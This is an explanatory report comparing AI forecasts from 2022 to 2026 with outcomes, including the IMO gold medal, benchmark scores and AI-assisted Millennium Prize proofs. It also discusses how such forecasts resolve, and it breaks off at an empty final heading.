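# AI milestones that arrived sooner than forecast, 2023 to 2026

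## How to tell whether a forecast was too slow

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of when a system will reach some ability, or of how large some quantity will be on a given date, such as a test score, a company's revenue or the share of working hours in which people use AI. Since 2022, research groups have gathered thousands of these forecasts from specialists, practised forecasters and the public, and enough have reached their dates to be compared with what happened. Over the same few years, some forecasts proved far too fast and others far too slow.

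AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which a panel of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) had given a 2.3% chance in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It had predicted a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, when the best model scored 74.5%, but it had slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

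A forecast is an underprediction if it put a milestone too late or a quantity too low, and an overprediction if it put the milestone too early or the quantity too high. The record contains plenty of both and can be read in two ways. One is that forecasters used to underestimate AI, learned from their mistakes, and no longer do. The other is that the error depends on the kind of question, so the same people in the same month can underpredict progress on a mathematics test and overpredict a change in public opinion.

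These readings lead to different expectations. If forecasters have caught up, forecasts from 2025 and 2026 should be too slow about as often as they are too fast, whatever their subject. If the error depends on the kind of question, forecasts on a given subject should keep missing in the same direction from year to year, and that direction should differ between subjects. Both readings could also be partly right, since forecasters could have learned about benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models) and about nothing else.

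People hold both readings, and recent evidence bears on each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts were all too slow, while company leaders were a little too fast. This counts against the idea that underprediction has ended. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, comes close to the idea that forecast error depends on the subject. Nardo reviewed a well-known 2021 essay that tried to describe the world of 2026 and found that its technical forecasts mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Several of those misses were overpredictions, such as a larger surge of AI propaganda than the one that came.

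### What makes a forecast gradable

A forecast can be graded only if it has a date, a probability or a median, and a rule, written in advance, for settling the question. The claim that AI will soon transform medicine has none of these, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. A forecaster's median is the date or value they think the result has an even chance of exceeding. A group's median is the middle forecast. Settling the question by the rule is called resolution.

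A forecast's baseline depends on which scores count. At the end of 2024, a public survey asked people to forecast the best score any model would reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) did not count this score because it took the best of five attempts. The survey accepted only single attempts, since a working engineer usually has no hidden answer key for picking the best one. A looser rule would have raised the baseline by many points.

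A forecast question can also become impossible to settle if the rules it relies on change. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models in four areas, but OpenAI replaced the rating scheme in April 2025, and the question on persuasion could no longer be settled. Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists its final grade as yes. Where no measurement exists, organisers sometimes appoint a judge. One tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

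An event can surprise people without any forecast having failed, because nobody may have written down a date to grade. If a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance and it happened, that alone is not a failure, since about one in ten such events should happen. Similarly, about half of all events should arrive before the forecaster's median date. A single early arrival is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster was too slow, but the evidence is much stronger if the outcome was beyond nearly everything the forecaster thought possible. A long run of early arrivals is also much stronger evidence, though it counts for less when one breakthrough settles several questions together.

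The judgment also depends on whether the forecaster gave a median or a most likely date. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, not their median forecast, which was later. This is common because a milestone can arrive decades late but only a few years early. Treating the dates in such a scenario as medians makes its writers seem to have expected faster progress than they did.

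### Measuring how early or how late

For milestones with a date, the wait ratio compares the actual wait with the forecast one:

wait ratio = (actual date − forecast date) ÷ (median date − forecast date)

Here "forecast date" means the day the forecaster made the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in January 2024 gave January 2032 as the median date for a laundry-folding robot, and the robot arrived in January 2026. The forecast wait was eight years and the actual wait was two, so the wait ratio is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the milestone came on the median date, and a ratio above 1 means it came late. The AI Futures Project's "pace of progress" is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so a pace of 0.65 corresponds to a wait ratio of about 1.5.

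A milestone that has not arrived has only a minimum wait ratio, which grows every month. A forecast with a median in the 2050s can so far have resolved only as too slow, so the choice of which forecasts to count can bias any tally.

Test scores need another measure, since ten points are not the same achievement everywhere on the scale. The share of the gap closed divides the rise in a score by the distance that remained:

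share of the gap closed = (final score − starting score) ÷ (100 − starting score)

Suppose the best model starts at 40% on a test, the median forecast for the end of the year is 70%, and the actual result is 85%. Forecasters expected models to gain 30 of the 60 remaining points, or half, but models gained 45, or three quarters.

The result depends on the starting score, which is sometimes in doubt. For Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If the final score were 80%, models would have closed 69% of the gap to 100% when measured from 35%, or 64% when measured from 45%.

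A score of 100 is not always a sensible ceiling either. Computer science students completed only 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, has no percentage scale. Early gains also count for little under this measure. Todd argues that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because scores tend to climb steadily on a logarithmic scale, and that some forecasts were too slow because forecasters missed this. Measured by the share of the gap closed, those two steps are 2% and 11%. The measure works best for tests on which models have already made substantial progress.

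### Who makes the forecasts

Most of the forecasts that can be graded in this way come from three projects, which put different people under different conditions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered 172 questions, ranging from scores on AI benchmarks to the chance of human extinction by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

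The XPT's experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Readers discussing the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the next batch is due in 2030.

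The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on its first three surveys, with 339 experts. They invited much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and let them recommend others. Many did not take part. Of the 1,640 people from industry on the full list, 57 had completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues therefore reweighted the answers to match the people they had originally set out to reach, which did not change their main conclusions. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies or did very well on a public forecasting site.

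LEAP's surveys are monthly, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. On many questions, respondents give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so a grader can see how wide a range they allowed. Their pay depends partly on accuracy, and the scoring formula gives them the highest expected pay when they state what they really believe. Respondents see the resolution rule before they answer, but Murphy and colleagues still had to drop a question on AI in school lessons because so many people misread it.

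The LEAP panel answers questions about both what AI can do and how it affects the world. One survey, which the institute summarises in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about scores on a hard programming test and about the share of beginners among new hires at large technology companies. LEAP also repeats some questions. In spring 2026 it asked again how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records higher answers than nine months before, especially from superforecasters. Forecasters do revise their answers, but an upward revision may still be too small.

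The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was more informal. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, opened it to anyone from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, to record people's expectations before the year unfolded. AI Digest advertised the survey on social media, by newsletter and through its own networks, and 421 people answered at least some of the questions. They forecast five benchmark scores, OpenAI's danger ratings, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

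Respondents were mostly early in their careers and had high expectations of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, its invitation to the next edition, the AI Futures Project says the aggregate forecast for 2025 (the median of respondents' medians) was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

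This better result does not show that forecasters learned from the XPT's low benchmark forecasts of 2022. The AI Digest survey drew people who already expected fast progress and asked them to look one year ahead, whereas the XPT's participants were looking several years ahead. Either difference could explain the improvement even if nobody changed their mind. LEAP is better suited to detecting learning because it repeats some questions with the same people, but it began only in 2025.

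### The record before 2023

The claim that forecasters used to underestimate AI is only partly true. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (July 2023), Prieto reviewed the 69 questions that had resolved by June and checked where each true value fell within the combined forecast's range of outcomes. If the crowd did not lean toward high or low values, the true values should fall evenly across that range, from the bottom percentiles to the top.

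Prieto found no evidence of bias in the crowd's forecasts across all the questions together, but the errors differed by kind of question. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers on AI topics. It also overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but by too little to rule out chance. These errors cancelled out in the overall result, as one would expect if the error depends on the kind of question.

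Prieto was rightly cautious about this. One of the computing measures tracked the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may reflect the timing of academic conferences. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The crowd's average score was only a little better than that of someone who spread their bets evenly over the possible range, and well below the site's usual standard. The review is decent evidence that benchmark results were better than people expected, but weaker evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's wider effects, because several of its other measures barely reflected those effects.

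A second set of forecasting contests, on benchmarks, had similar results. Between 2021 and 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both forecast scores that were too low, and that the actual results fell far into the upper tail of what they had thought possible. Results that far out count as a failure of the forecast in the strict sense, not only a surprise. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best, while superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating scores, despite their better general record.

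## A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters in Steinhardt's contests predicted how well AI would do on mathematics problems with short answers. In the 2022 XPT, forecasters considered a harder kind of mathematics and predicted the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils.

On each of the IMO's two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with full proofs. Human experts mark each proof from 0 to 7, so the highest possible score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Gold goes to roughly the top 8% of contestants, so the score needed depends on how well they do that year. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten contests before 2025, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*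 (2025) points out, and the other seven required five.

XPT participants made their last revisions on October 31, 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by July 2025, while the tournament's AI experts gave it 8.6%. Accounts of the tournament put the median year at 2035 for superforecasters and 2030 for the AI experts. The experts' figures probably rest on very few people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) counts nine AI experts behind one of the tournament's other AI forecasts and five behind another.

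### From silver to full marks

Google DeepMind came within a point of gold in July 2024, using two specialised systems together. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes both. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, when gold required 29. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions. The systems had easier conditions than the contestants, because people translated the problems into formal language for them by hand and they took up to three days on some problems.

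The systems that reached gold level in July 2025 were general-purpose language models. Google used a version of its Gemini model with Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as the pupils', but did not examine the system or how Google had run it. Google had trained the model further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on IMO questions.

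An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. OpenAI had not entered the contest, so the IMO certified only Google's result, but OpenAI announced its score first, on July 19, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

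Models already available to the public did much worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025) tests released models on contest problems as soon as the problems appear, before they can enter any training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of these models on the 2025 IMO. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the model, given four attempts at each problem, solved one and earned substantial partial credit on two more.

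Some of this gap came from how people used the models. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* reports that researchers soon obtained correct solutions to five of the six problems from the same public Gemini model by making it check its own work in several stages. Such a set-up is called a harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further turns. This was an easier test than the contest, because the researchers could adjust their method after the problems were public. The result still suggests that a released model was closer to gold in July 2025 than its first scores implied.

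A year later AI systems were getting full marks. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored the maximum 42 points at the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in a family of three (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei announced a perfect score too. Only seven of the 666 human contestants managed one (The Standard, 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). The companies received the problems after the pupils had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for all four. The contest is now saturated, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

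### How early was the gold medal?

The gold-level results of July 2025 came about 2.7 years after the final XPT forecasts. If the median forecasts of 2035 and 2030 refer to the July contests, superforecasters expected a wait of 12.7 years and the AI experts expected 7.7 years. The wait ratios (actual wait divided by expected wait) are therefore 0.21 for superforecasters and 0.35 for the AI experts.

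These numbers may depend on what counts as an AI winning gold. Forecasting questions have differed on whether the AI must write formal proofs, how long it may take, and whether its makers must release it. The last condition matters most. The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed AI contest on which several forecasting questions drew, required developers to open-source the system before the first day of the olympiad, so neither of the 2025 winners would have qualified.

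Metaculus forecasts of when an AI would win gold differed noticeably between versions of the question. In early 2025, the median forecast for an open-source AI was April 2026, in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). By about the middle of that year, it had slipped to June 2026, while the forecast for any publicly available language model was January 2026, according to figures listed beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* explains that the bettor removed the open-source condition from the wager's terms.

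Requiring formal proofs would probably not have changed the year, because Harmonic, whose system writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems in 2025 as Google and OpenAI. Removing the time limit would not have moved the date to 2024 either, because Google's systems were one point short of gold that year. They would have reached gold in a year with a cutoff of 28.

A more serious objection is that the models were lucky with the problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 50 is "brutal". An IMO usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 he rated five of the six at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth at 50. Epoch AI therefore argued that the medal was little evidence of new ability, since existing models had already solved problems as hard as the five. It was impressed by the reliability of the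 experimental models, which had one submission per problem and left no gaps in five proofs.

In a 2022 discussion of the question, a former IMO silver medallist noted that five problems in the 2015 contest happened to suit machines, and that a specialised AI might have scored 35 there while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth, a combinatorics problem. In 2025, AI systems scored 35 without solving the sixth problem, again in combinatorics, although they were general language models rather than the specialised program the medallist had in mind.

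If the 2025 paper had contained two hard problems, Google and OpenAI might well have missed gold. But the perfect scores of 2026 limit how much this luck can have mattered. If the milestone is dated a full year later, to the day an AI solved every problem on the paper, the wait ratios rise to 0.29 for the XPT's superforecasters and 0.48 for its AI experts, so it still arrived in less than half the time they expected.

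### Forecasts from other dates

In November 2021, a year before the XPT, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, discussed the chance that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest. Christiano put it at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt progress in AI than Christiano did, and the two had been looking for a question on which their forecasts would differ as a result. Their odds appear in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

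The post also sets out how much credit each person should gain from being right. Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so a gold medal would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano gave 92% to the outcome of no gold, against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of only 1.1, so that outcome would be about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. Christiano did not think readers should shift their trust this far, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

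Christiano had competed at the IMO in 2008 and thought this experience had hurt the forecast. Christiano at first thought the medal was well over five years away, then raised the estimate to 8% within a week of looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. Just before the 2025 contest, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called the forecast a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Christiano also thought that four years of public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what they had expected.

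In the same exchange, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The hardest problem was defined as number 6, unless number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was number 3. In 2024 AlphaProof solved number 6, which only five contestants had managed, but the exception applied that year and AlphaProof had failed number 3. No system solved number 6 in 2025. This more cautious forecast therefore held, partly because of that exception.

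People bet on the question in prediction markets for more than three years. On Manifold, a site that uses play money, the price of a contract can be read as a probability. Soon after the market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement opened in early 2022, one trader reported pushing it down from 58% to 40%, so early traders thought gold was far more likely than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did. The price jumped when Google announced its silver-level result in 2024, and commenters reported it at 81% to 85% after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

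The price then fell to 45% in the days before the 2025 contest, and it reached 93% only after OpenAI announced its score. Over three years, the typical forecast became more accurate, rising from 2.3% and 8.6% in the XPT to roughly even odds, but the market became less accurate in the last six months.

Poor results from language models probably explain part of the fall. In March 2025, leading models scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest of comparable difficulty that also requires proofs. Traders cited these scores in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a market with stricter written rules. That market fell from 77% in early April to 52% at a later reading. Newer models soon did better on the same contest, but confidence did not fully recover.

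Doubts about settlement also held prices down, so a low price could reflect a contract's wording as well as a low opinion of AI. The older market would pay out only if Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged the result, and one trader argued that nobody could be more than 80% sure of that. At one point real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another trader guessed that the real-money prices were for an open-source AI. Kalshi's real-money contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, depended on verification by the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that offers a prize for an AI gold.

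Epoch AI published more detailed forecasts just before the 2025 contest. It gave AlphaProof or a similar formal system a 70% chance of gold, but gave only a 60% chance that a language model would solve even three problems. It put the chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a truly creative solution, at 5%. Google's and OpenAI's language models both solved problem 3. It was unusually easy for its position that year, so the miss was partly bad luck, but forecasters who had followed the subject closely were still surprised by which kind of system won. Epoch AI's forecast was much better on whether AI would win gold than on how.

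### Three more benchmark questions

Forecasters in the XPT also predicted how well AI would score on three benchmarks: MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The table shows the probability that each group assigned to the actual results, with the olympiad for comparison. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

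| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The olympiad surprise proves little by itself, because events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in every 43 cases, and the XPT had 38 resolved questions. A low probability for the correct answer is also normal when a question has many possible answers. For example, a forecaster who divides a test's scores into ten ranges and gives each 10% will have given the correct range only 10%, whatever the score.

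The participants underestimated how well models would score on all three benchmarks, and the medal came sooner than they expected. Forecasters in Steinhardt's contests had also underestimated progress on MATH. The four errors are not independent, because better language models improved all four results.

By the reasoning in Christiano's post, the olympiad result alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further from the truth. The superforecasters' caution about new technology made them less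 accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

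## Famous open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics, unlike olympiad problems, have no known solution, and mathematicians have worked on some of them for more than a century. The best-known collection is the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in May 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each, with no time limit. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002.

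The list suits forecasting because it is short and fixed, no developer can train a model on answers that do not exist, and an outside body decides when a problem counts as solved. But one success in 25 years is very little evidence of how often to expect others, and the outside body works slowly.

### What forecasters expected

In the LEAP panel's second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, at least one Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. They answered between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The experts disagreed widely, as these figures from Murphy and colleagues show.

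| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts (at most) | Median expert | Highest quarter (at least) | Highest tenth (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median forecasts for 2030 of 20.5% from the superforecasters and 20.4% from the experts. LEAP reports that the experts, the superforecasters and the public gave largely similar answers for all three dates.

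Respondents with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. One respondent with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

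Many of the low forecasts rested on doubts about what language models can do. A mathematician on the panel wrote that models could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Other respondents thought that a solution would need new concepts, and that a system trained on existing text could not supply them. Another expected AI companies to make little effort because such problems have no commercial value.

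Some forecasts were low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a solution, and in Perelman's case more than seven years passed. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Mayland said Hassabis's statement influenced these numbers most, and thought other forecasters might have missed it or given more weight to the fine print.

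A narrower Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035 in June 2026, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Only 17 people had made a forecast, so the median is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. In June 2026 the question still looked hard for machines. Howlett (2026) reported new results that challenged AI's promise in this area and pointed to a more human approach, in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*.

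Three months later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that singularities can form. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI credited an internal system and published a written proof and a version in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof had used at the 2024 olympiad. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI heard rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. They reached the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

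The rumours are part of a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been working in the same area for almost a year with AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. They made a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had trained the model on their sessions in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster publish first or write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

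A problem is easier once people have reason to think that a solution is within reach, so the 88 hours may overstate how quickly the system would have succeeded without the rumours. The date of the solution would probably have changed little, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were also close to publishing and had relied heavily on AI. Hassabis's forecast ran out in July 2026, about two months before a different company solved the problem.

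### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These other zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by no more than a constant times √x · log x, which is close to the smallest error possible.

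In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new partial result. On November 20 Alpöge announced a full proof, made with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis, which replaces the whole numbers with objects called function fields. That argument relies on a step with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right situation in which to try them. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and, in Alpöge's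 words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs less than six weeks, from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to November 16.

### What the Lean code establishes

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge published a four-page note and a library of Lean code, but no conventional paper. The library has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in the proof depends on a small program called a kernel, which checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

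The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day after the announcement, certifies that the proof is correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The communities checked four things:

- **The statement.** The code could prove a sentence that only resembles the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted.
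- **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the library is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The logic.** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

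Two mathematicians published detailed checks of their own. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no additional unproved assumptions. Some older versions of the checkers could not process the file because they did not support one of its constructions, but newer versions accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all the files on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

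Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped with both the proof and the checking. This is a small concern, because the results come from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun on the same files. One of the independent checkers takes less than four minutes on a large machine.

The Lean code shows that the theorem is true but doesn't explain why in a readable way. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models, and it had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it fully proves. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly.

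### Which forecasts have resolved

By early December 2026 none of the Millennium Prize forecasts had formally resolved, because each one depends on more than a correct proof.

LEAP's rule first requires the Clay Institute to credibly report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. A majority of five specialists must then agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. The Riemann proof seems likely to meet the second requirement, given Alpöge's description. Someone could object that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, is working on a separate proof, but Masullo says that the 940-page manuscript is far from ready.

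It is less clear what counts as a report from the Clay Institute. Mayland took it to mean formal acceptance under the prize rules. The institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Under its full rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) decides for itself whether a solution has gained that acceptance. On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will resolve as no, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. On a looser reading, an explicit statement from the institute that someone had found a solution might be enough.

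In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It still describes the Navier–Stokes results as claims. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal verification was much less developed, but it stands by their principles, which concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

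Metaculus requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof probably fails the first condition, since Alpöge chose the strategy. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to meet it, although people chose the problem and launched the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to mathematicians at OpenAI in its summary, so people could easily disagree about independence. Journal publication may also take a long time. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before they write it up in a form others can follow.

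### How early were the proofs?

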